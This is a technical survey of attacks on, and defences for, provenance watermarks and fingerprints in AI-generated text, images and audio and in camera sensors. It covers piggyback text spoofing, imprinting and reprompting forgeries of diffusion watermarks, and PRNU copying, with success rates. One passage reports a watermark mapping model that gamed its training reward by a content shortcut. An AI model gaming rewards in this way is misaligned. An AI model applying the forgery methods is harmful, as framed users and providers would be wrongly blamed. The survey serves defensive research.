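Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bileve*, describe an automated version for an attacker who can query the detector. A language model edits the text to make it as offensive as possible within a limited number of word changes. If the detector rejects the result, the program lowers the limit and tries again. In one example, a humorous list comparing people with cats became a list comparing men with women, and the *z*-score fell only from 10.9 to 10.5. The paper gives examples of the attack but no success rate.

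Defences against watermark stealing don't stop piggyback spoofing. Pang and colleagues found that switching among three secret keys cut the success rate of a stealing attack from 91% to 13%, but a piggyback spoofer never estimates a key. The altered text still matches whichever key the provider used.

### What the attacker can't choose

The attacker can alter only text that the model will generate. If the model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, there is no watermarked explanation to alter, and a few edits won't turn unrelated text into one. Pang and colleagues therefore describe the attack as less flexible than stealing the watermark. It works best when a small change is enough to make the text harmful, such as inserting a false date, reversing a medical warning or aiming an insult at a different group.

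An attacker can partly get around this restriction by choosing the prompt with the edit in mind. In the earlier example, a harmless comparison involving cats became harmful once the cats were replaced. By the bound above, a strongly watermarked text can also contain a long passage written by the attacker and still pass.

An attacker who can see the detector's exact scores can avoid the restriction. Pang and colleagues had an unwatermarked model write the text and, at each step, kept whichever of its three most likely tokens scored highest. For the red-green watermark, the detector accepted 98% of these texts, and the attack used about three queries per token. Adding noise to the scores stopped the attack and lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise was the same each time for a given text, so an attacker couldn't remove it by averaging repeated queries. Adding noise doesn't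 prevent piggyback spoofing, which needs no detector.

### Is it forgery or editing?

Whether a check is wrong to pass altered text depends on what a positive result means. If it means that the model wrote the text as it stands, the attacker has caused a false result. If it means only that much of the text came from the model, the result is true, and the attacker has edited a document and lied about it, as anyone can do with a quotation.

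Researchers generally treat such edits as forgery, and Huang and colleagues list piggybacking as one of three kinds of spoofing. That seems right when a provider is accused of publishing hate speech, since the accusation concerns the altered words. But correcting a wrong date changes the watermark in the same way as falsifying a correct one.

Researchers disagree about what a detector should report after someone edits watermarked text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, want the watermark to survive a paraphrase but disappear when someone reverses the sentiment or adds hate speech. *DualGuard* (2025) objects that losing the watermark only withdraws the attribution, without identifying the malicious content or tracing its source. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting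 Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, want the detector to report any visible change, harmful or not.

### Tying the watermark to the meaning

Most text watermarks can't reveal a change of meaning because each green list depends only on earlier words. If an attacker changes the last word of "K.G. is widely acknowledged as good" to "bad", the evidence from every other word is unchanged.

Liu and colleagues compute a single green list from the meaning of the whole text. This requires a complete text, so the provider's model first writes an answer without a watermark and then paraphrases it, favouring the green tokens. The detector computes a green list from whatever text it receives. This list should be nearly the same as the original if the meaning hasn't changed, and the text will then contain many green tokens. If an attacker has reversed the meaning, the list should be different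 and the detector should no longer find the watermark.

A separate mapping model turns meaning into a green list. Liu and colleagues train it by contrast, using triplets that contain an original text *x*, a harmless paraphrase *x*⁺ and a harmful alteration *x*⁻. Training minimises

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(x^-))-\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(x^+))+m\bigr),$$

where *f* is the mapping model's output, sim measures how similar two outputs are, and *m* is the required gap. Suppose *m* is 0.3 and the original has a similarity of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the harmful version. The loss is 0.2, so training pushes the harmful version away. Once its similarity falls to 0.6, the loss is zero.

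Liu and colleagues tested the method on 200 texts from each of two collections, with two language models. The AUC was 0.96–0.99 before edits and fell to 0.19–0.38 for texts with reversed sentiment or added hate speech. The original red-green watermark had an AUC of 0.94–1.00 on texts edited in these ways.

These figures limit how many altered texts could pass, though they don't give the detector's catch rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, a text must outscore about 99% of ordinary texts to pass. An AUC of 0.38 means that a randomly chosen altered text outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one only 38% of the time, so at most about 38% of altered texts can pass.

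The results for harmless edits are less reassuring. The detector often couldn't tell paraphrased texts from ordinary writing (AUC 0.67–0.81), and a strict threshold would probably reject many of them. The original red-green watermark did about as badly (0.67–0.78), so the new defence doesn't seem to be the cause.

The main drawbacks are having to write every answer twice and train the mapping model. A language model rated the text's quality 2.82 out of 3, compared with 2.83 for the original red-green watermark.

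In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, An, Liu and colleagues (2025) improved the method by rewarding the mapping model directly for correct detection. The AUC rose to 0.95–1.00 for paraphrases and fell to 0.01–0.05 for hate speech, so at most about 5% of hate-speech forgeries could pass at a 1% false positive rate. Reversed sentiment remained harder to catch, with an AUC of 0.25–0.37. The mapping model also needs retraining for each new language model.

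During training, An and colleagues found that the mapping model could earn its reward by recognising hate speech and giving it a low score, whether or not the text had ever carried a watermark. A detector that does this responds to the text's content instead of tracing its origin. They reduced the problem by penalising the model when altered but unwatermarked texts moved away from a neutral score.

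Neither group tested false facts like those GPT-4 inserted in the ENIAC example. The mapping model may well miss such changes, because it began as a sentiment classifier for tweets and changing 1945 to 1445 hardly affects a text's tone. The defence also helps people who want to remove a watermark, since they can do so if they are willing to add an insult.

### Signing the text

Bileve, a scheme by Zhou and colleagues, adds a digital signature to a robust watermark. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can verify with a public key. If someone changes the message, the signature no longer matches.

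Bileve signs the first 44 tokens of the answer and hides the 256 bits of the signature in the next 256 tokens. A public hash function assigns each token a 0 or a 1, and Bileve picks the highest-ranked candidate whose bit matches the signature. The ranking also follows a key sequence, which leaves a fainter statistical pattern across the whole text, and this pattern survives edits that break the signature.

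The detector first checks the signature. If the signature is invalid but the statistical pattern is present, someone has altered the model's text. If there is neither a valid signature nor a pattern, the text came from elsewhere. If the signature is valid but the provider doubts that its model wrote the text, another test compares the pattern across the text. An irregular part suggests that someone replaced words without changing their bits, while a pattern that is regular throughout suggests that the model's own safeguards failed.

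Zhou and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the tokens in each text generated by OPT-1.3B. The signature check failed every time, while the statistical pattern still identified 99.8–99.9% of the texts as the model's own. Bileve would therefore report almost all of them as altered. It would also report harmless edits this way, because the signature check doesn't depend on a change's meaning. Zhou and colleagues gave only individual examples of edits designed to reverse the meaning.

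A single replaced word could be harder to catch. The signature covers only the first 44 tokens, and each later token carries one of its bits, so about half of all replacements among the later tokens will have the right bit by chance. Zhou and colleagues consider this attack rare because the new word must also fit the context. But the hash function is public, so an attacker can check synonyms. If "bad" has the wrong bit, "poor" may have the right one. The further test found the altered fifth of a text in their demonstration, but one changed word among 60 would probably have little effect on it.

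Feng and colleagues, who propose a rival scheme, ran Bileve's official code on Llama 3.2 1B and found that the signature failed on 91.1% of even the unaltered texts. Bileve signs the model's tokens, but the detector receives ordinary text and may split it into different tokens. For instance, a model might write "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the detector reads it as one token. When Feng and colleagues gave the detector the original tokens, every signature passed, so their setup doesn't seem to be at fault.

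They also found that Bileve's text had a perplexity of 62.2, compared with 10.3 for their own scheme, and that checking one text took 144 seconds. High perplexity is expected because when only one word fits, Bileve must use another about half the time. Zhou and colleagues had also measured higher perplexity but reported that human readers noticed no loss of quality.

### Pairing a robust signal with a fragile one

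A single signal can't both survive an edit and reveal it, so Feng and colleagues' scheme, Cocktail, puts two into every token, a robust one to identify the model and a fragile one to expose changes. Both use SynthID-Text's tournament method, with separate keys. The robust signal depends on the previous token, so an edit damages it only locally, while the fragile signal depends on all the preceding text, so an edit disrupts it from that point to the end.

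The detector computes a robust score and a fragile score. If both are high, it reports the text as intact. If only the robust score is high, it reports the text as tampered with. If the robust score is low, it reports no watermark. In one example, nine word changes in a 200-token text turned a "best swimsuit" into a "worst swimsuit" and a tiki-bar "renaissance" into a "decline". The robust score fell only from 11.29 to 10.63, while the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78.

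Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B, with 500 texts for each combination of model and prompt collection. The alterations included reversed sentiment and random word substitutions. Cocktail flagged 89.5–100% of altered texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unaltered ones. The best single-signal watermark caught at most 23.1% of altered texts.

Cocktail counts even harmless edits as tampering, so it treats a corrected spelling the same way as a reversed verdict. It does ignore changes that readers can't see, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, and falsely flagged only 1% of texts altered in this way. After paraphrasing, Cocktail still recognised the model's text in 79–92% of cases, depending on the test and on the balance between the two signals. Giving the robust signal more weight improved recognition of paraphrased text, but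 Cocktail then caught slightly fewer alterations. The text's perplexity stayed within the range of the other watermarks.

The high catch rate applies to edits spread through the text. Random substitution replaced at least 5% of the tokens, or 15 in a 300-token text, so the first change usually came within about the first 20 tokens and disrupted nearly all of the fragile signal. Inserting a single "not" halfway through would leave about half of the signal intact, and inserting one in the final sentence would leave almost all of it. This weakness matters because the last sentence of a review or a medical summary often contains the conclusion. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest scoring the end of the text separately.

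They also argue that Cocktail would flag stolen watermarks as tampering, because the fragile signal is harder to forge, but they didn't test this. Even if they are right, the tampering flag would wrongly imply that the provider's model wrote an earlier version of the text.

Detecting tampering doesn't show who wrote the harmful words. If a model produces hate speech and a user corrects a comma near the beginning, Cocktail will probably report tampering, and the provider could blame the user for the hate speech.

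## How can a watermark be put on a picture or recording the generator never made?

An attacker can copy the watermark from a picture the generator did make onto an unrelated photograph. Any harmless generated picture will do, whereas a piggyback spoofer has to find genuine text that is already close to what they want. The copying method depends on where the provider put the watermark. Some providers add it to the finished picture by slightly changing its pixels. Others use semantic watermarks, which are embedded in the diffusion model's starting noise.

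### Watermarks added to finished pictures

A watermark added after generation is like a second, faint picture laid over the first. Anyone who can estimate that faint picture can lay it over a picture the generator never made.

The copy attack, which dates from 2000, estimates the watermark from a single marked picture. The attacker runs a noise filter over the picture and subtracts the filtered version from the unfiltered one. The remainder contains much of the watermark, mixed with some of the picture's own fine detail. The attacker then adds this remainder to a photograph, more strongly in textured areas such as foliage, where people are less likely to notice it. The attack requires neither the key nor the detector, but it works only if the mark doesn't depend on the picture, because a mark computed from one picture's content won't fit another.

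A trained model can estimate the watermark better than the filter can. The attacker trains it to score clean pictures higher than artificially disturbed ones, then adjusts the marked picture until it scores as clean. The estimate of the watermark is whatever the adjustment removed.

An attacker who has many marked pictures can average them. The differing contents mostly cancel out, leaving a mark that is the same in every picture. If the contents are unrelated, they vary about 70 times less in an average of 5,000 pictures than in a single picture.

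An attacker can also forge a watermark by training a diffusion model on watermarked pictures. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, WMCopier, published in 2025. A diffusion model learns from example pictures how to remove noise step by step. If all the examples are watermarked, the model learns to reproduce the watermark too, much as a language model does when it trains on watermarked text. The attacker adds a little noise to a photograph and has the model remove it, which leaves the watermark in the restored photograph. Further optimisation improves the result. Lee and colleagues point out that WMCopier was tested mainly on marks added to finished pictures, so the tests provide little evidence about semantic watermarks.

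### How semantic watermarks work

Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the latent of a 512 by 512 pixel picture has 16,384 numbers. Generation starts with noise, which is 16,384 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model removes the noise over about 50 steps, and a decoder turns the resulting latent into a picture.

With the usual sampling methods, the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture. Someone who has the model can therefore run the steps backwards and estimate the starting noise from the picture, even without the prompt. This is called inversion. A provider can hide a pattern in the starting noise, then later invert a picture and look for the pattern.

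The watermark shows up in the picture's content, such as the position of objects and the shape of their edges. It has no faint layer to filter out, and it survives compression and added noise well. The usual test cases are the Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading schemes.

Tree-Ring uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. It overwrites some of the waves in the starting noise with a secret pattern of concentric rings. The detector inverts the picture, reads the same waves and computes

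$$x=\sum_i\left(\frac{f_i-t_i}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where $f_i$ are the values it finds, $t_i$ the values in the secret pattern and σ the spread of the values it finds. A small *x* means a close match. The detector converts *x* into a p-value and reports a watermark if that is low enough. Tree-Ring only shows whether the mark is present, not which user made the picture.

Gaussian Shading can also identify the user. It takes a 256-bit user number, repeats it 64 times to get 16,384 bits, and encrypts them. Each encrypted bit sets the sign of one number in the starting noise. Encrypted bits look random, so the noise looks ordinary. The detector estimates the starting noise from the picture, reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. It then finds the registered user whose number matches best. With 100,000 users and a false positive rate of one in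 a million, about 181 of the 256 bits must match. A random guess would match 128 on average.

The majority vote lets the detector work with a very rough estimate of the noise. If inversion gets only 55% of the signs right and the errors are independent, the vote still recovers about three quarters of the bits, which is enough to pass. A forger therefore needs only a rough copy of the noise.

### Reprompting and imprinting

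Inversion requires a model, so the designers of semantic watermarks assumed that attackers couldn't forge the mark while the provider's model stayed secret. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) showed that this assumption is wrong. They forged watermarks from a single picture, using an unrelated public model as a proxy for the provider's.

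The simpler attack is reprompting. The attacker inverts a marked picture with the proxy model to estimate its noise, then uses that noise and a new prompt to generate a picture of anything the proxy can draw. This takes between 30 seconds and two minutes. If the detector rejects the result, the attacker can try another prompt. Against Gaussian Shading, they can also redraw every number in the noise while keeping its sign, which gives a different picture with the same watermark.

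Reprompting can't mark an existing photograph, but imprinting can. The attacker encodes the photograph as a latent $z^{(c)}$ with the proxy's encoder and looks for a small change δ that minimises

$$\left\lVert\, I\bigl(z^{(c)}+\delta\bigr)-z_T^{(w)}\right\rVert,$$

where *I* is inversion with the proxy and $z_T^{(w)}$ is the noise estimated from the marked picture. The photograph then inverts to nearly the same noise as the marked picture, although it still looks like itself. The program improves δ in small steps, and 150 steps took 25 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. In one example, Müller and colleagues moved the watermark of a generated diving cat onto a photograph of the moon landing. If a customer named Alice had generated the cat, the provider would conclude that she had also generated the moon landing.

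They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy against several models they had watermarked themselves. The table shows the percentage of forgeries the detector accepted.

| Watermark | Model imitated | Imprinting, 50 steps | Imprinting, 150 steps | Reprompting, several tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | SDXL | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian Shading | PixArt-Σ | 91 | 96 | 100 |
| Gaussian Shading | FLUX.1 | 66 | 95 | 88 |
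| Tree-Ring | SDXL | 72 | 99 | 100 |
| Tree-Ring | PixArt-Σ | 55 | 84 | 99 |
| Tree-Ring | FLUX.1 | 12 | 23 | 35 |

The detector also traced every accepted Gaussian Shading forgery to the intended user. The imprinting figures don't depend on access to the detector, since the attacker could run 150 steps and publish the result. The reprompting figures count a success if any of several pictures passed (nine for Gaussian Shading and three for Tree-Ring), but an attacker without the detector wouldn't know which one to publish. A single reprompting attempt succeeded 66% of the time against Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1 and 13% against Tree-Ring.

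Gaussian Shading did worse even though its detector was far stricter, with a false positive rate of one in a million compared with one in a hundred for Tree-Ring. Its redundancy is probably part of the reason. FLUX.1's latent has 16 channels, compared with four in the other models. Tree-Ring puts its rings in only one channel, so its signal is weaker in FLUX.1. Gaussian Shading uses all 16 and stores 256 copies of each bit, which helps the forger as much as the provider.

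Tree-Ring on FLUX.1 is still vulnerable. Its 23% is 23 times the rate for ordinary pictures, and averaging works much better. Müller and colleagues forged the watermark 90% of the time by averaging 5,000 marked pictures. With only ten, they still succeeded 63% of the time, though the forgeries were visibly distorted. Averaging never worked against Gaussian Shading, which uses a fresh key for each picture and so leaves no common pattern. Earlier researchers had reported success, but they had reused the same key.

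### Why the pattern carries over between models

Surprisingly, one model can recover noise that another model used. Müller and colleagues tested this by reprompting across all 49 pairings of seven models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and their close relatives recovered nearly all of each other's watermark bits. Forgeries also carried over well between models with similar architectures, even when different groups had trained them from scratch on different pictures.

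This is partly because the models compress pictures in similar ways. Müller and colleagues encoded 100 photographs with each model's encoder and compared the latents. Models with similar latents generally made better proxies for each other. Common Canvas's makers trained it independently, but it appears to use exactly the same encoder and decoder as Stable Diffusion 2.1.

But similar encoders don't explain everything, because the attack also worked easily between Mitsua Diffusion One and Common Canvas, whose encoders are very different. Position may also matter, since each number in the latent corresponds to a small patch of the picture, and noise in one corner mainly affects that corner whichever model removes it. This would fit the fact that rotating or cropping a picture damages the watermark badly, while deleting parts of the picture does much less harm. Müller and colleagues didn't test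 this explanation directly.

Retraining a public model gives a provider little protection against watermark forgery by someone who has the original. Müller and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 10,000 anime pictures, then used the original model to forge the retrained model's watermark. Further training made forgery harder at first, but the effect levelled off after about 4,000 steps, and the forgeries still passed the watermark check.

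### Visible damage

Imprinting changes the photograph. After 150 steps, the forgeries had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about a tenth of the full brightness range. They look less damaged than that, because much of the error comes from edges that have moved slightly. Large shapes survive well, but small faces and lettering can be noticeably distorted.

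The attacker can protect those areas with a mask. The program leaves the masked part of the latent unchanged and pastes the original pixels back at the end. The attacker can also stop after fewer steps. Against SDXL with Gaussian Shading, 99% of forgeries passed after 20 steps, so severe damage is mainly a problem when the proxy differs greatly from the provider's model.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models*, avoid the slow optimisation. Their attack, Plug-and-Plant, uses a diffusion model built to sharpen or restore pictures. Such a model normally starts from random noise and uses the input picture as a guide. The attacker replaces the random noise with noise estimated from a watermarked picture, so the model redraws the input picture with the watermark in it.

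Plug-and-Plant runs up to 50 times faster than imprinting. Zhu and colleagues tested it with several public restoration models on photographs of scenes and faces. When they forged SDXL's Gaussian Shading watermark, the detector accepted 99–100% of the forgeries and nearly always identified the intended user. Imprinting did equally well on the same photographs, so Plug-and-Plant's advantages are speed and image appearance. The paper concentrates on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, although it calls the attack universal. A restored photograph can also look cleaner than the original without being accurate, because the restoration model adds some fine detail that wasn't in the original.

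### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help

A typical forgery would still pass a stricter Gaussian Shading check, even on FLUX.1, the hardest model to forge against. Lowering the false positive rate from one in a million to one in ten quadrillion ($10^{16}$) raises the requirement from 181 matching bits to 202, but Müller and colleagues' forgeries against FLUX.1 matched about 207 bits on average after 150 steps.

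On SDXL the margin is larger. The imprinted pictures in Zhu and colleagues' tests matched 92–94% of the bits on average, and even a detector set to a false positive rate of one in $10^{32}$ requires only 87.5%.

A stricter threshold would also reject genuine pictures that someone had compressed or otherwise altered. Müller and colleagues applied ordinary disturbances to genuine watermarked pictures and compared their scores with those of forgeries. Genuine pictures with random black and white specks scored about as low as the forgeries, and some forgeries scored as high as untouched originals, so no threshold separated the two groups.

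### A small reproduction

*Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) repeated the reprompting attack as a university course project in Bangladesh. It used Müller and colleagues' published code to imitate SDXL, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy. The detector accepted five of six forgeries, all six genuinely watermarked pictures and none of six unmarked ones. Each attack took about five and a half minutes on a free online service, so an attacker doesn't need expensive equipment.

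Six attempts with a single secret key can't give a precise success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97%, which includes the 97% that Müller and colleagues reported for a single attempt. The reproduction is still evidence that the attack works outside the lab that invented it.

The published detector calculates *x* but returns only the p-value, so Tamim and colleagues rewrote it to report both. Genuinely watermarked pictures had an average *x* of 1,097, forgeries 1,391 and unmarked pictures 1,624. The rejected forgery scored 1,558, well inside the range of the unmarked pictures. Forging produced a weaker copy of the watermark, a difference that a detector giving only a yes or no does not show.

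### How good a copy can be

Lee and colleagues argue that a copy made with a different model must always be worse than the original. They describe the attack with rate-distortion theory, a branch of mathematics about how accurately someone can reconstruct a signal from limited information. Their lower bound on the forger's error is

$$D_{\min}(R)\ \ge\ D_{\text{irr}}+\sigma^2\,2^{-2(R-I_{\text{pen}})}.$$

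Here *R* is the amount of information the forger gets from the marked picture, and σ² is the variance of the noise. $D_{\text{irr}}$ measures how much the proxy's estimate of the noise differs from that of the provider's model, and $I_{\text{pen}}$ is the information lost because of this difference. As *R* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but $D_{\text{irr}}$ stays, and more computing power can't remove it.

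The formula is better read as a model of the attack than as a proof that forgeries must be flawed, because it assumes that the mismatch between the models adds an error instead of deriving that error from how diffusion models work. The measurements are more convincing. When SDXL inverted its own Tree-Ring pictures, the mean squared error between the recovered noise and the original was 0.41. Using Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a proxy raised the error to 1.22. It would be about 2 for two unrelated noise patterns, so the noise recovered by the proxy is a poor copy but clearly related to the original.

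This limit doesn't prevent forgery, because a poor copy is often good enough. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading both tolerate large errors. Some newer schemes tolerate less error, at least when the proxy model differs from the generator. Lee and colleagues tested three relatives of Tree-Ring with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy. After 100 steps of imprinting, the detector accepted at most 4% of the forgeries against FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, but 55–100% of those against SDXL.

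Success also depends on the choice of proxy, and newer public models may make better ones. With Stable Diffusion 3 as the proxy and the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the provider's model, reprompting forged Tree-Ring 97% of the time and Gaussian Shading 99% of the time. A cryptographic design based on error-correcting codes resisted reprompting almost completely when the two models differed, but reprompting forged it 97% of the time when both were Stable Diffusion 2.1.

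### Checking the recovered noise

If forged noise differs from the original in a regular way, the provider can look for that difference. Lee and colleagues propose a check that runs before the watermark detector. The check inverts the submitted picture to recover its noise, then compares it with the noise from which the provider generated the marked picture.

The check uses two measures. The first is the angle between the two noise patterns, treated as vectors with thousands of dimensions. Vectors of noise with this many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they differ almost entirely in direction. The second measure divides the latent into small patches, compares how the numbers within each patch vary together, and focuses on the patches that differ most.

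When the attacker used a different model from the provider's, the angle separated reprompted forgeries from genuine pictures perfectly in most combinations tested (AUC 1.000), and the AUC was never below 0.91. When both used the same model, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.98. Lee and colleagues consider that case less realistic, but it may be fairly common because many services build on public models. An AUC in that range could also leave many forgeries undetected if the provider wants very few false alarms.

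Needing the original noise is a serious practical limitation. The provider could save just the random seed for each picture and recreate the noise from that. But it also has to know which of perhaps millions of pictures the forger started from. If it can identify that picture, it could often expose the forgery more simply by comparing the two, for example when the original shows a diving cat and the forgery shows the moon landing.

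Honest editing could also cause false alarms. Lee and colleagues found that most common alterations left the genuine noise recognisable, but that adding noise and some other kinds of damage spread the scores out. They also considered an attacker who knows about the check and tries to evade it by removing the old watermark before imprinting a new one. They argue that this would ruin the picture and distort the noise even more, but they didn't run the attack. An attacker could instead include the check's measures in the optimisation, and the experiments don't show how well the check would work against that.

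### Recordings

An audio watermark is usually a faint signal spread through the sound, so the methods for finished pictures should in principle work on recordings too. An attacker can filter a marked recording, subtract the filtered version from the original, and add the difference to a real recording of someone's voice. If many recordings carry the same signal, averaging them can reveal it. If the provider publishes the program that adds the watermark, the attacker can run it on the real recording.

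Forged audio watermarks could also mislead detectors that weren't designed to find watermarks. An audio deepfake detector is a model trained to tell real speech from synthetic speech by its sound. If speech generators watermark their output, many of the synthetic training examples will carry a watermark and the real ones won't. The model can then learn to recognise the watermark instead of the qualities of synthetic speech.

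Suppose half of a deepfake detector's training recordings are real, and 90% of the synthetic ones carry a watermark. If the detector labels every marked recording as fake and every other one as real, it will be right 95% of the time without learning anything about voices. It will also look accurate in any test that uses similar recordings. But a politician could add a watermark to a genuine recording of a bribe, and the detector would label it fake. If a fraudster used a generator that doesn't add a watermark, the detector would label the fake voice as real.

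Developers can discourage this shortcut by adding watermarks to some of the real training recordings, so that the mark no longer predicts whether a recording is synthetic. They can also test the detector on marked real speech and unmarked synthetic speech, which would reveal the problem before anyone relied on the results.

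## Can the natural traces of a model or camera be imitated?

A forger can copy a camera's noise pattern from photographs its owner has published. Imitating an image generator's traces is much harder if the forger doesn't have the program that checks for them. A language model's typical answers may be the easiest to fake, because a dishonest seller can pass the test questions on to the real model. Nobody adds these fingerprints deliberately, so they have no secret key.

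### Copying a camera's noise pattern

The pixels of a camera sensor aren't equally sensitive to light. In every photograph, a pixel that is 1% more sensitive than average records a brightness of 202 where it should record 200. The pattern of these deviations differs between cameras, so investigators use it to link photographs to cameras.

To measure the pattern, an investigator subtracts a filtered copy of a photograph from the original, as in the copy attack on watermarks. The remainder *W* is roughly

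$$W = aIK+\Theta,$$

where *I* is the photograph, *K* the sensor's pattern, *a* a factor that depends on the content, and Θ the random noise that is different in every photograph. In a single photograph the random noise swamps the pattern, so the investigator averages it out over *N* photographs:

$$\hat K=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i I_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i^2}.$$

Bright photographs get more weight in the estimate because their deviations are larger. The investigator then checks whether the remainder of a new photograph correlates with the estimated pattern.

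Anyone who has enough of the owner's photographs can make the same estimate. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen point out in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (2010) that the pattern is essentially a watermark, which makes it vulnerable to the copy attack. The forger takes a picture *J* from another camera and computes

$$J'=J\,(1+\alpha\hat K),$$

where α sets the strength. If the pattern is too weak, the check misses it, and if it is too strong, it looks suspicious. The forger can tune it by comparing the result with a real photograph of a similar scene from the owner's camera.

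In Goljan and colleagues' experiments, the forgeries looked identical to the originals, with a typical change of less than one brightness level out of 255. A careful forger also has to avoid other giveaways, such as JPEG compression settings that the owner's camera never uses. Starting with a picture from the same camera model removes some of these problems.

### The triangle test

A copied pattern also contains a little random noise from each photograph that the forger averaged. This noise is different in every photograph, so if a suspect picture shares some of one photograph's noise, the forger probably used that photograph.

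Goljan and colleagues' triangle test looks for these leftovers. The owner takes new photographs with the camera and estimates the pattern from them. The test then compares the suspect picture, an old photograph and the new estimate with one another. If the two pictures share only the sensor's pattern, the correlation between their remainders should be about

$$\hat c=\frac{\rho_I\,\rho_{J'}\,\mu}{q^2},$$

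where $\rho_I$ and $\rho_{J'}$ are the correlations of the old photograph and the suspect picture with the new estimate, μ corrects for differences in content, and *q* is the quality of the estimate. Suppose the correlations are 0.15 and 0.10, μ is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The prediction is then 0.023, and a measured value of 0.04 would suggest that the forger used the old photograph.

The formula tends to predict too low a value, so the owner has to calibrate it on photographs that the forger can't have used. Goljan and colleagues calibrated it on 669 such photographs. They forged the pattern of one Canon camera onto photographs from another and set the false positive rate to one in a thousand. The table gives the range of detection rates across six forged pictures.

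| Photographs the forger averaged | Detection using a photograph the forger averaged | Detection using a second forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 63–95% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 40–85% |

The last column covers the case where the owner has two forged pictures but none of the photographs the forger used. Both forgeries contain the same imperfect copy of the pattern, so they resemble each other more than two real photographs would.

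Averaging more photographs weakens the leftovers from each one, and Goljan and colleagues expect the test to be unreliable on single photographs when the forger has used more than about 200. But the rates in the middle column are per photograph, so an owner who still has all 100 photographs behind a forgery can expect the test to pick out at least 20 of them. By chance, it would pick out about one in a thousand. Combining the evidence helps even when the owner doesn't know which photographs to suspect. In one example, the test caught 48% of the used photographs individually, but it exposed the forgery 99% of the time when it pooled 40 candidates, about half of which the forger had used.

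Barni, Nakano-Miyatake and colleagues (2018) report in *Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification* that a newer attack, which estimates the pattern block by block, greatly reduces the pooled test's accuracy. Goljan and colleagues' conclusion that it is very difficult to plant a pattern without leaving a trace therefore holds only for the forging methods they tried.

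The test also depends on the accused person's help. A newspaper that receives a suspect photograph can't run the test unless it has other pictures to compare and either the camera or a reliable estimate of the camera's pattern. An accused owner who has sold the camera and deleted the old photographs would have little to offer in their own defence.

### Imitating an image generator

Image generators leave statistical flaws that people can't see. Fine detail may be too weak, for instance, or neighbouring pixels may have unusual combinations of values. The flaws vary between generators, so a classifier can learn to tell which generator made a picture.

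Yao and Juarez (2025), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested 14 such methods on pictures of faces from 12 generators, three of them diffusion models and nine of older types. Some methods measure pixel values or frequencies, while others train a neural network to learn which features to use.

The forger starts with a picture from one generator and tries to make the method name another. The attack program adjusts the pixels to minimise

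$$-\log P(\text{chosen generator}\mid x'),$$

where *x′* is the altered picture and *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen generator. No pixel may change by more than 2.5% of the brightness range, and the changes were invisible.

Yao and Juarez considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker who has the method can calculate which changes to a picture will fool it. One who knows only which generators the method can identify can train a stand-in classifier on pictures from those generators and use it to calculate the changes. An attacker who knows neither can only blur, compress, resize or add noise to the picture. This may remove a fingerprint, but the attacker can't choose which generator the picture will be attributed to. The table shows percentages for six of the 14 methods.

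| What the method examines | Correct on unaltered pictures | Forged with the method | Forged with a stand-in | Removed with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues chosen by a neural network | 98 | 100 | 6 | 78 |
| Frequencies in small blocks | 95 | 99 | 14 | 93 |
| Pairs of neighbouring pixel values | 91 | 52 | 11 | 85 |
| How fast fine detail fades | 79 | 26 | 26 | 100 |
| Noise left after filtering | 67 | 98 | 1 | 10 |
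| Distance from real pictures | 64 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

Forging fingerprints was much harder than removing them. When attackers had access to the fingerprinting method, the best attacks removed fingerprints 87% of the time and forged them 44% of the time, averaged over the 14 methods. When attackers had only a stand-in for the method, these figures fell to 59% and 9%. Removal succeeds if the method gives any of 11 wrong answers, while forgery requires a particular one.

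Even the 9% probably overstates the forger's skill. If removal succeeds 59% of the time and the method then names one of the other 11 generators at random, it will name the forger's target about 5% of the time. Yao and Juarez also counted an attack as successful if any of six settings worked, but a forger without access to the real method wouldn't know which of the six pictures to publish.

However, these were general attacks, and Yao and Juarez expect attacks designed for a particular method to do better. The method that examines leftover noise works much like the camera check. It resisted the stand-in attack almost completely, but Yao and Juarez didn't try the camera forger's approach of averaging the noise from many pictures and adding it to another, so its 1% result isn't good evidence that it would resist copying.

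The results also don't cover passing off a real photograph as AI output, since every forgery started with a generated picture. That may be easier, because if a check has only two possible answers, real or AI-generated, avoiding one means getting the other, so forging a trace is no harder than removing one.

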